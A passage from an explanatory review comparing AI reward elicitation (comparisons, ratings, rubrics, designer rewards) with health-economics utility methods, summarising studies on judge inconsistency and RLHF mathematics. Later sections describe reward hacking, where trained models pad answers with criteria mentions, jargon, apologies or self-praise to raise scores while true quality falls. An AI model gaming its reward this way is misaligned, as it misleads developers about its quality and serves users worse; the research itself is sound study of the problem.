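Gambles could also reveal how much better one outcome is than another. Knox and colleagues explain why with a simple game. A safe move earns nothing, and a risky move is equally likely to win some amount or lose 10. The risk is worth taking if the win is 11 but not if it is 9. Comparing only the outcomes gives the same ranking in both cases, with the win first, nothing second and the loss third. Only a question about the gamble itself would distinguish the two cases, which is why von Neumann and Morgenstern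 based utility on gambles.

Nobody seems to elicit rewards for language models in this way yet. Whitfill and Slocum mention choices between lotteries only as an idea for future work. A rater could choose between a chatbot that always gives a middling answer and one that gives an excellent answer with some probability and a poor one otherwise. If the rater is indifferent when the chance of an excellent answer is 67%, the middling answer is two-thirds of the way from poor to excellent.

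The question is realistic because chatbots give answers of varying quality to the same prompt. It would avoid the fear of death that may distort a standard gamble, but it would still assume that raters take probabilities at face value.

### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of written criteria for a good answer, each with a weight. In the study by Gunjal and colleagues, a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, usually guided by a reference answer. It labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers weighted these labels 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. Another model then judged which criteria an answer met. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

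Suppose a parent asks what to do about a two-month-old baby with a fever. An imaginary rubric might score two answers like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get urgent medical care (essential) | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains how to take the baby's temperature (important) | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Lists warning signs (important) | 0.7 | Yes | No |
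| Mentions regular feeds (optional) | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Avoids recommending aspirin (pitfall) | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| **Reward** | **3.6** | **2.6 / 3.6 = 0.72** | **1.9 / 3.6 = 0.53** |

This rubric method works like a questionnaire with a value set. The criteria correspond to the questions of the EQ-5D, the judge's verdicts to the patient's answers, and the weights to the value set's deductions for each health problem. But the EQ-5D asks every patient about the same five dimensions, while each prompt here gets its own rubric. The EQ-5D's weights also come from interviews with the public, whereas the rubric weights here come from four numbers that researchers chose.

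The long answer scores higher even though it leaves out the one thing the parent needs to know. The short answer would score higher only if the essential criterion had a weight above 1.7. Adding up weights assumes that enough minor virtues can make up for any failure. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this kind of reward by editing answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming an extra medical item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. It also found that training on such a reward made answers worse when judged by doctors' criteria.

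Their remedy is to group related criteria and give credit only when an answer meets every criterion in the group. If urgent care and aspirin formed one group, the long answer's reward would fall to 1.7/3.6, or 0.47, and the short answer would win. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which covers questions about images, cancels all other credit when an answer has a confirmed pitfall. The old British EQ-5D weights had a milder rule of this kind, an extra deduction when any dimension was at its worst level. Dolan estimated that deduction from people's answers, whereas the AI researchers chose their rules themselves.

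Researchers now set the weights themselves in several ways:

- In *Focal Reward* (2026), GPT-4o reads each question and assigns weights that add up to 1. The method can then adjust them during training.
- *RUBAS* (2026), on the safety of AI agents, compares different weights in training experiments and keeps the ones that work best.
- *MetaRubric* (2026) starts with four classes of severity and gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the model still fails.
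- *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) fits the weights for coding tasks so that the rubric ranks attempts in the same order as their actual results. Its reason is that weights assigned by a model can overemphasise secondary behaviours.

The last approach has the firmest basis, but it needs a result to check against, which medical advice and poems rarely have. *MetaRubric*'s weights serve a different purpose from a value set's because they combine how much a criterion matters with how much practice the model needs. In all four cases, the weights come from developers, models or training results, not from trade-offs made by the public.

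Gunjal and colleagues also let the judge read the whole rubric and give a single score from 1 to 10. This worked slightly better than their fixed weights. It avoids setting weights by hand, but nobody can see how much weight the judge gave each criterion.

### Rewards written by a designer

A designer can also write the reward without asking anyone to judge the system's outputs. In the delivery game, a van earns 50 points for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep and usually loses a point or two for each step. The system's score is the total. The designer has to know what these outcomes are worth relative to each other and foresee every way a system might earn points.

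Adding a constant to every reward can reverse the goal. Knox and colleagues describe a task in which a system loses one point per step until it reaches its destination. If it gained a point per step instead, its best strategy would be never to arrive. The constant is harmless when a chatbot writes one answer, but it matters when a system can decide how long to continue, just as the zero point of the health scale matters when a treatment prolongs life. Comparing clips of equal length by their total rewards cannot reveal the right constant, because the constant adds the same amount to both totals.

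For mathematics and programming, the reward is often 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else. Gunjal and colleagues point out that this is a rubric with a single criterion. It leaves little room for disagreement about the answer, but it gives a correct easy sum the same reward as a correct difficult proof.

### The closest health methods

The standard gamble has no counterpart among these formats. The others resemble the following health methods:

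| Feedback format | Closest health method | Where the resemblance is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Discrete choice experiment | Raters compare texts, not states of health they might live in, and often see each pair only once |
| Numerical rating | Rating scale | The rater is often a model, and may see one answer at a time instead of placing several on a line |
| Thumbs up or down | Asking whether a state is better or worse than being dead | Being dead is the same comparison for everyone, while each user has a private standard for a good answer |
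| Stated price | Time trade-off | The rater names a sum of money without paying it, and money is not part of what the score measures, as years are in a QALY |
| Rubric | EQ-5D with a value set | The criteria change with every prompt, and the weights do not come from trade-offs made by the public |
| Designer's reward | Weights set by a minister, as Culyer, Lavers and Williams proposed | Training searches automatically for any way to score well that the designer overlooked |

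## Do different feedback formats give AI systems different rewards?

Researchers have asked people and AI models to judge the same answers in two formats, much as health economists valued the same health states with two methods. The verdicts often differ, but many of the differences are ties in one format that become preferences in the other, and judges also contradict themselves when the format stays the same.

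### Ratings against comparisons in 2023

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) reports an early test. Alpaca-7B, a small language model, wrote five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, then rated each answer on its own from 1 to 7. It also compared pairs of answers, picking the better one or calling them equal. People judged 500 of the pairs in both ways.

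The researchers turned the ratings into verdicts, so that an answer rated 5 beats one rated 4. These verdicts differed from the direct comparisons for 59.4% of pairs with human judges and 58% with GPT-3.5-Turbo. (The paper's introduction swaps the two figures.) Most of the disagreements involved a tie:

| Rating and comparison gave | Human judges | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| The same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
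| A tie in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

When both formats produced a winner, the winner was the same about two-thirds of the time for people and slightly less often for the model. Overall agreement was still poor. Chance alone would have produced agreement on about 33% of pairs for people and 38% for the model, given the shares of ties and wins in each set of verdicts.

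Format may not be the main cause of the human disagreement, because 13 people gave the ratings and another 13 made the comparisons. People who used the same format also disagreed a lot. One person's comparisons matched the majority view of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when just one side called a tie. Differences between people don't explain the model's 58%, since GPT-3.5-Turbo gave both the ratings and the comparisons.

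Bansal and colleagues also collected ratings with both answers in a pair visible, and each answer got a mark from 1 to 7. For 58% of 500 pairs, these marks implied a different verdict from the marks given to each answer alone. Both formats used the same scale, so seeing the other answer may have changed the marks, as the other states on the line changed ratings in the health studies. But two rounds of separate ratings might also disagree, and without that comparison we can't tell how much of the 58% is noise.

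The choice of format also affected which system looked best. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca wrote 64 answers and each reward model selected its favourite. People then judged the selected answers against those of an older OpenAI model, again in both formats. The table gives the improvement in win rate over an Alpaca answer picked at random:

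| Reward model trained on | People compared answers | People rated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | +11.2 points | +4.3 points |
| Ratings | +5.3 points | +5.0 points |

Each reward model beat the other when people evaluated in the format it had learned from. But the difference in the last column is only 0.7 points, or about four of the 553 instructions. A developer would have found a clear winner using comparisons but little reason to prefer either model using ratings.

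### The same experts in both formats

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the format from differences between people by having the same experts use both formats. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three kinds of painting. They rated every painting from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique, and compared pairs of paintings on the same qualities.

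The experts agreed more closely when they compared paintings than when they rated them. On an index where 1 means that everyone ranks the paintings identically, agreement was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with ratings. Agreement was higher with comparisons in 14 of 15 combinations of painting type and quality, and the advantage remained when the researchers used equal numbers of judgements from each format. One likely reason is that a strict expert's 3 can mean the same as a generous expert's 4, and this difference in strictness doesn't matter when they only have to say which painting is better.

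The ratings were still useful, because comparisons alone don't show whether the best painting in a set is excellent or merely the least bad. Zhao and colleagues therefore took the order from the comparisons and fixed the scale with paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. With the scale fixed this way, two statistical methods for turning comparisons into scores differed by an average of 0.16 points out of five, compared with 0.28 without it. Health economists similarly use time trade-offs to place the results of discrete choices on a scale where being dead is 0.

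### Scoring one answer or choosing between two

AI models now do much of the judging, and several studies have compared the scores they give with the choices they make between two answers. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that scores and choices conflicted for 23% to 37% of pairs, depending on which of four models was judging. Some of the conflict came from the five-point scale, which gives many unequal answers the same score. When the researchers used a 100-point scale and averaged the scores the judge considered likely, the conflict fell from 23% to 15% for the most consistent judge and from 28% to 23% for GPT-4o.

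*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 judges on 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy set, the answers came from six models of very different ability, and in the hard set they all came from one strong model. GPT-5-Chat's scores agreed with its choices between answers for 78% of easy pairs and 42% of hard ones. No other judge did better on either set. The hard set is more like reinforcement learning, in which a judge has to distinguish between several answers from the same model.

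Part of the disagreement between scores and choices comes from unstable choices. Reversing the order of the two answers changed GPT-5-Chat's choice for 44% of hard pairs, so we should not expect its choices to match its scores very often. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices were more stable, with 25% changing, but they still disagreed with its scores for about two-thirds of hard pairs. Ties in the scores count as disagreements here, and they are likely when all six answers are good.

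Feng and colleagues suggest that models lack a well-calibrated scale for scoring single answers, and that when models compare two answers, their criteria shift from pair to pair. To test the second idea, they had judges write down criteria once for each question and use them for every pair. The share of choices that changed with the order of the answers fell by 16%, so shifting criteria seem to be one cause of these changes but not the main one.

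### When comparing makes judgement worse

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, looked for features that appeal to a judge more in one format than in the other. Four AI judges first assessed pairs of chatbot answers. Another model then rewrote the losing answer in each pair to sound more confident, more learned and complex, or more agreeable. It was told not to change facts or correct errors. When the judges assessed the pairs again, their verdict flipped in favour of the rewritten answer about 35% of the time if they compared the answers and 9% if they scored them separately.

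Some of those flips may be reasonable, since tone can be part of what makes an answer good. Another of their tests avoids this problem by telling the judges to consider only whether an answer followed formatting instructions, such as using exactly three paragraphs. When two answers followed the instructions equally well, judges who scored them separately gave them the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs. Judges who compared them directly could also call a tie, but did so only 2% to 7% of the time and tended to choose the rewritten answer. When a confident answer had broken one or two of its three instructions, direct comparisons became much less accurate, while the accuracy of separate scores barely changed.

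Tripathi and colleagues argue that putting two answers side by side exaggerates small differences between them. If the answers are equally good, the most noticeable difference may be tone. They recommend scoring each answer separately when a task has a clear standard of correctness.

### When comparing makes it better

Other researchers have found the opposite. *PersEvalBench* (2026) contains 403 pairs in which one answer makes appropriate use of what a chatbot knows about the user and the other does not. On a five-point scale, AI judges scored the right answer higher in 63.0% of pairs and scored both answers the same in 35.9%. When they compared the answers directly, they chose the right one 89.0% of the time.

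The comparisons also favoured the wrong answer more often, for as many as 11% of pairs, compared with only about 1% for the scores. A developer who can discard ties may prefer the scores, but one who needs a verdict on every pair will do better with comparisons.

A longer scale doesn't necessarily prevent ties. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a judge that used only about 20 different scores on a 0–100 scale and gave two answers the same score 67% of the time. When GPT-5 compared 7,000 pairs directly, it recovered differences that the scores didn't show.

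The recommendations conflict because they come from different kinds of pairs. Many of the pairs Tripathi and colleagues tested had no real difference in quality, so the judges were right to call a tie, and comparing the answers created false preferences. A tie is a mistake in *PersEvalBench*, where the answers do differ. Developers don't know in advance which kind of pair they have, but *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a useful warning sign. Two OpenAI models gave pairs of answers nearly equal scores, with average gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, yet picked winners when asked to compare the answers directly. For many of those questions, the winner changed when the researchers repeated the comparison.

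Most of the inconsistency comes from pairs of answers that are nearly equal in quality, and these pairs often matter least. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) points out that a judge can contradict itself repeatedly on such pairs and still rank a set of systems correctly. The raw disagreement rate is therefore a poor measure of how much the format affects the reward.

The largest test of the consequences found no best format. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three AI judges assess 15,406 answers in five formats, which included a yes-or-no verdict, a 1–5 rating, a 0–100 score and comparisons. With yes-or-no verdicts, two or more answers shared the top score for 77% to 78% of prompts, so the selection among them was random. The 0–100 scale worked like one with only 7 to 12 levels. The researchers then trained 66 models on the selected answers. Models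 trained on judged answers beat models trained on a random selection, but no format was detectably better than another. (These models learned by imitating the selected answers. In reinforcement learning a model searches for whatever scores well, so small differences between formats could matter more.)

### Do the raters have an opinion?

A format can record a preference only if the rater has one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, kept the format the same and looked for people who had rated the same thing differently. They used two existing datasets of ratings on 100-point scales: PRISM, in which people rated chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful prompts were.

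They distinguish four kinds of response:

- The person has no real opinion and answers because the task requires it. One person rated the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
- The person constructs a preference on the spot, as in the theory that some psychologists apply to health utilities. A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 from the same person, who may have found it balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.
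- The task has gone wrong. Someone gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that merely repeated the prompt, and had probably not read it properly the first time.
- The person has a real preference, although it may not be fully settled.

PRISM contained 44 cases in which the same person gave identical exchanges ratings at least 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of them as no real opinion, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as failures of the task and 1 as a real but unsettled preference. These proportions describe only the inconsistent cases, so they do not mean that most raters lack opinions. The researchers also based their classification partly on the content of the exchange, so it is unsurprising that they put all the inconsistent ratings of greetings and similar small talk under "no real opinion".

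PluriHarms has no repeated prompts but includes three pairs of prompts with the same meaning in different words. The same person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in different technical language.

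Inconsistent raters also tended to be more lenient. When the researchers divided the PluriHarms raters at the median, the more consistent half gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average. Removing the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. (The paper's introduction gives 13.2 points as the shift in the mean after this removal, but the detailed results give it as the gap between the two groups. If the groups were the same size, dropping one would move the mean by about half as much.)

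This doesn't show that the verdicts became more accurate. A person who rates every prompt close to 100 will look very consistent, because the scale leaves little room for the ratings to vary. Consistency and high harm ratings may therefore be correlated partly because the scale has an upper limit. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unclear whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters produces a better reward model. They could not predict who would be inconsistent from people's demographics or political views, so a developer can't easily screen for inconsistency in advance.

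They also concede that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another. They are concerned about judgements of values, such as harm, political neutrality and emotional support. Feng and colleagues' small study of people is consistent with that concession. Twenty graduate students judged answer pairs from 50 questions, and a different student judged each pair in reverse order. The two students disagreed on 15% of easy pairs and 33% of hard ones.

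### Several good answers, one winner

Even when raters' opinions are stable, some of the information in them can be lost when they are converted into a reward. Some early language-model projects let raters choose among eight degrees of preference for one answer over another, but according to Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), training used only which answer the rater preferred.

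Pooling many people's verdicts can remove more information. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, give the example of the year Malaysia became independent. The answer is 1957 if the question is about the Federation of Malaya and 1963 if it is about the larger country of Malaysia. A system that learns only the most popular answer will treat the other as worse, although both are right in context.

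In one study, 20 Malaysians read three chatbot answers to each question on subjects such as religion, language and work. They marked each answer as acceptable or not, and could accept all three or none. Three people judged the answers to each of 107 prompts. For 79% of the prompts, at least two of the three accepted more than one answer, so choosing a single winner would discard other acceptable answers.

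People accepted 65% of all the answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had more than one answer with majority support, close to the 79% observed. The 79% therefore doesn't show that the extra answers reflect distinct cultural views, although the written reasons people gave suggest that some do. The study does show that the raters often found several answers acceptable, which they couldn't have expressed if forced to pick one.

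A reward model would not discard the runner-up entirely, since answers with similar win rates get similar scores. But it can't learn from comparisons whether both answers are good or both are bad. DPO doesn't avoid the problem of pooling either. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that DPO removes the separate reward model but still has no theory of whose preferences should count.

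### Bias or inconsistency?

In health, the standard gamble usually gives higher utilities than the time trade-off, and probability weighting explains much of the gap. The two methods' utilities can be compared directly because both scales have fixed points at dead and full health. Scores from comparisons of AI answers have no fixed zero, so a stable bias between formats would have to show up as a certain kind of answer doing better in one format than in another.

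The most consistent difference is that judges call fewer ties when they compare answers than when they score each one separately. This held for the people and the model in the 2023 experiment and for all four judges that Tripathi and colleagues tested. The difference does not affect which answers the judges favour.

There is some evidence of a bias towards particular answers, but only for AI judges. With all four AI judges, direct comparisons gave an advantage to confident, complicated and flattering answers. For people, the evidence is weak and sometimes contradictory. In the 2023 experiment, the answers people chose and those they rejected both averaged 49.5 words. According to the paper's abstract, people favoured dense answers when rating, but in one of its worked examples they favoured a dense answer when comparing. Even AI judges were not always biased in the same direction. Gondara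 and colleagues found that comparisons favoured answers in a particular position, but the position varied from judge to judge.

Collecting more judgements averages out random inconsistency but does not remove a bias that all the judges share. If the judges slightly favour flattery, a reward model trained on a million of their comparisons will learn to reward flattery.

To tell the two apart, researchers would need the same people to judge the same answers twice in each format, some days apart. Suppose people's comparisons match their own earlier comparisons 82% of the time, and the verdicts implied by their ratings are equally repeatable. If both formats measure the same preference with the same amount of random error, a person's comparisons and ratings should also agree about 82% of the time. Agreement of only 65% would mean that the format itself makes a difference.

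The answers should also differ in one respect at a time, such as length or confidence, but be equal in quality. If reversals favour longer and shorter answers equally often, length is not the cause. If 80% favour the longer answer when people compare, and this holds for new people and questions, the format has a stable bias. Both formats should allow ties, and the rating scale should be fine enough that most ties are deliberate.

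To show which format is right, researchers would still need tasks with known rewards, like the delivery game that Knox and colleagues used.

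## When does a disagreement between reward measures change what an AI system does?

Two measures can score the same answers differently and still train the same behaviour. If a chatbot can always produce the best answer, any two measures that rank the answers the same way will lead it to the same choice. Scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 for a poor, a middling and an excellent answer then have the same effect as scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 1.0.

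The two measures can lead to different behaviour when the chatbot faces a trade-off, such as the earlier choice between steady and erratic answers. Under both measures, an even chance of the excellent answer or the poor one averages 0.6. A middling answer scores 0.5 on the first measure, which therefore trains the chatbot to gamble, and 0.8 on the second, which trains it to play safe.

### Multiplying a reward

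RLHF usually penalises a model for drifting from its starting point, and this penalty creates a trade-off even when every answer's quality is certain. Write π_ref for the starting model's chance of giving an answer, *r* for the answer's reward and β for the strength of the penalty. If training balanced the reward against the penalty perfectly, the new chance of each answer would be proportional to:

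π_ref × exp(r/β)

Physicists call this the Boltzmann distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), language-model researchers largely rediscovered results from control theory in the 2000s.

The reward appears only as r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect, because it multiplies every probability by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1.

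The gaps between rewards do matter. Suppose the starting model gives a poor answer 50% of the time, a middling one 40% and an excellent one 10%. This is the chance of an excellent answer after training:

| Penalty (β) | Middling answer scores 0.5 | Middling answer scores 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 21% |
| 0.1 | 97% | 65% |
| 0.02 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

When the penalty is very weak, the model can move far enough from its starting point to always choose the highest-scoring answer, regardless of the gaps between scores. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) proves more generally that, for a family of reward transformations, the resulting models become the same as the penalty's weight, β, approaches zero.

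Some training methods rescale rewards. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained AI judges with a bonus that doubled the reward for a correct verdict if the judge was usually right whichever order the two answers appeared in. They used GRPO, which divides the rewards for each prompt by their spread, so the bonus cancelled out and had almost no effect on what the judges learned.

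In health care, the cost-effectiveness threshold is a little like the penalty. If every treatment's QALY gain doubled, every ICER would halve, and NICE would accept the same treatments as if it had doubled its threshold. But health economists can't rescale QALYs freely, because the scale is fixed at 0 for being dead and 1 for full health.

### Changing the gaps

The Bradley-Terry model often gives very different scores to answers that people would consider almost equally good. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two answers that raters prefer to a reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. If the reference answer is already good, the two are probably hard to tell apart. Yet with β at 1, training on the raw scores multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first's by ten.

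Their alternative uses the logarithm of the chance that an answer beats the reference. This keeps the answers in the same order but reduces the factor of ten to 1.01.

Gaps matter even more when developers add several rewards together. Suppose one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. The raw scores add up to 4.39 for both answers, so training favours neither, but with the transformed scores it favours the first, more balanced answer by a factor of 1.8.

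Wang and colleagues used both kinds of score to train a small Google model to be helpful and harmless. The transformed scores gave better results at every penalty strength they tried, and quality fell with the raw scores when the penalty was weak. Other AI models judged the quality, so the result depends partly on those models' standards.

### Moving the zero

When a system can decide how long to continue, adding a constant to its rewards is like moving the zero point of the health scale. Ten more years in a health state valued at 0.1 add 1 QALY. If economists raised the zero point by 0.2, the state would be valued at −0.1 and the same ten years would subtract 1 QALY. A positive reward at every step encourages a system to continue, while a negative one encourages it to stop, even if that means abandoning its task.

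*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports both effects in systems that learn by copying an expert. Systems given only positive rewards failed in every environment and always continued until time ran out. Systems given only negative rewards did better when completing the task was the only way to stop. When they could stop in other ways, they stopped sooner but succeeded less often than systems with rewards designed to be neutral.

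*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes one remedy, which is to treat a finished task as continuing forever with a reward of 0 per step. This plays the same role as setting the utility of being dead to 0. Comparing a clip in which the task has ended with one in which it continues can then reveal the right constant. Knox and colleagues found that without a fix, the usual formula for learning from comparisons performed catastrophically badly in tasks of varying length. The remedy shares a difficulty with the health interviews, because raters now have to judge whether continuing is better than having stopped.

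### Changes that leave the best policy alone

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule a system follows in choosing what to do. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward leave the best policy the same. Three kinds always do:

- **Scaling** multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
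- **Potential shaping** pays the system for progress and charges it for going backwards. A delivery van might gain a point for each street closer to its destination and lose one for each street further away.
- **Redistribution** moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping that action's average reward the same.

For potential shaping, the new reward for a step is:

old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

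Φ measures progress, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. Over a whole journey, the extra rewards add up to an amount that depends only on where the van started, so they don't change which route scores highest.

Other changes are also safe if they keep the best action best in every situation. But if the system chooses actions at random, with higher-reward actions more likely, scaling is no longer safe because larger rewards make its choices less random, just as they weaken the effect of the penalty in RLHF.

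These results assume a finite number of situations and actions, and a system that always knows which situation it is in. They also require Φ to be 0 once a task has ended, which is why adding a constant to every step counts as shaping only in tasks that never end. Training often cuts attempts short, so a van that runs out of time halfway keeps its points for getting closer. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that shaping can then change the best policy.

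The environment must also stay the same. Suppose a motorway is jammed half the time. One reward gives the van 10 points for a clear road and −10 for a jam, and another does the reverse. Both average 0, so they lead to the same route. In a city where the motorway is jammed 90% of the time, the first averages −8 and the second 8. Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards can agree perfectly in one environment but disagree by any amount about actions in another, if the probabilities of those actions' results are different there.

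They also prove that comparisons can reveal the gaps between rewards as fully as choices between gambles can, but only if the data are unlimited and the errors in the comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

The raw distance between two sets of scores is therefore a poor guide to whether they will train different behaviour. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that a reward and a version a thousand times larger rank all policies identically. A tiny reward and its negative are numerically close but rank policies in opposite orders. Only scaling, shaping and redistribution keep the ranking of all policies the same, so their measure removes these differences before calculating the distance between two rewards. A small distance on this measure limits how much a system can lose by training on the wrong reward.

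### Searching for the highest score

NICE uses health weights to judge existing treatments, and usually only a few are candidates for the same patients. AI training searches through a huge number of possible answers and moves towards whichever score highest, so it tends to find answers that the reward overrates.

An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how a rare error can take over. The starting model gives a good answer 49% of the time, a fair one 49% and a bad one 2%. Their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is correct for the first two but gives the bad answer 1.0. The formula for the penalty gives these averages:

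| Penalty (β) | Average reward | Average true value | Chance of the bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.76 | 0.74 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 10% |
| 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 23% |
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 86% |

At first, training helps because the model gives good answers more often and fair ones less often. As the penalty weakens further, the model comes to give mostly the bad answer, and the true value falls while the reward continues to rise. Researchers call this over-optimisation. The overrated answer can be ordinary. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

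The best-known early measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one reward model, the "gold standard", in place of human judges, trained other reward models on its labels, and then optimised language models against those imperfect copies. The gold-standard score rose roughly with the square root of the distance from the starting model, then fell. The usual penalty on this distance did not measurably improve the gold-standard score at a given distance, which suggests that it helps mainly by limiting how far the model moves.

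More data allows more optimisation before quality falls, but the benefit grows slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain followed the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that formula alone, the largest dataset allows about 1.4 times the gain of the smallest, with 500 times as much data. They selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a language model, and used a large reward model to supply the judgements. The law still needs testing with full training and human raters.

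### Recent evidence

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated errors in applying a rubric from faults in the rubric itself. They trained a small language model on medical and science questions, using another AI model to check which criteria each answer met. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then checked the same answers.

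With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's scores levelled off. At regular intervals, the researchers examined criteria for which the model had just begun to get credit. In medicine, the share of these new credits that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. Often the answer met only part of a criterion or merely mentioned the right topic. On a separate medical test, the model's score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its improvement. With a stronger checker, the share of rejected credits stayed between 15% and 21%, and the test score was still rising when training ended.

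The stronger checker did not correct the rubric. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the trained model's answers for 86% of medical prompts. When it judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers for 78%. Training had made answers more complete but also less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% went to correctness or to avoiding something. As with health questionnaires, whatever a rubric leaves out counts for nothing. (Mahmoud and colleagues trained each model only once, and the panel may share some of the checkers' blind spots.)

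In *Better Call Reward* (2026), training made a legal model's answers longer, with more citations and legal jargon. But the model's accuracy, a measure that doesn't depend on taste, fell. Of 320 test questions, it got 141 wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and only four right that it had previously answered incorrectly.

Raychev and colleagues found that training with a more accurate judge can produce a worse model. Their judges chose the better of two stories, with a larger model's choices as the gold standard. On a fixed set of human-written stories, judges that wrote out their reasoning matched the gold standard more often than judges that gave only a verdict. But in seven of eight comparisons, the verdict-only judges trained the writing model to higher peak performance. One reasoning judge trained a better writing model at 79% accuracy than it did after further training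 raised its accuracy to 82%.

The gold standard may also have scored some stories too highly. In one of the successful runs, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line. A different AI judge compared stories from the two kinds of training and chose those from training with verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to even. It is therefore unclear which kind of judge is better, but accuracy on a fixed test is clearly a poor guide to what happens once a model starts adapting to the judge.

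### Which errors training can exploit

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) both point out that an imperfect reward cannot cause a decline in performance if its error is the same size for every answer. A judge's fixed preference for long answers can cause one, because it raises some scores more than others.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this by giving judges known biases. Biases towards certain words and towards answers that praise themselves each led to reward hacking. No hacking appeared in two other settings.

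Developers can reduce the incentive to chase extreme scores by flattening the top of the scale. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) passes rewards through an S-shaped curve that never exceeds 1. But the curve keeps the order of the answers, so an overrated answer still ranks first, and with enough optimisation the model will still favour it. Developers can also retrain the reward model on fresh judgements. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

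### Do drug companies exploit health weights too?

Drug companies also respond to the measure that health services use to decide which drugs to buy. Weights that favour longer life give companies a reason to develop drugs that prolong it, and they have years to do so. When NICE changed its weights, it counted on companies responding in a similar way, by cutting prices. Errors in health weights can also last longer than errors in a reward model. England kept its old weights for decades, whereas a developer who notices that a chatbot apologises too much can retrain its reward model.

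The search is much slower in health care, though. To exploit a weight that is too generous, a company needs a drug that produces the right change in patients' questionnaire answers, and a trial to prove it. By contrast, each writing model in the main experiments of Raychev and colleagues produced about 180,000 stories for a judge to compare. Companies can change prices quickly, but a lower price saves the health service money, while an AI's overrated answer doesn't benefit the user.

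A chatbot's answer can also influence its judge directly, through a confident tone or a statement that it meets a criterion. A drug can't influence a value set this way. The closest equivalent is the evidence a company submits to NICE, which reviewers and a committee examine before making a decision.

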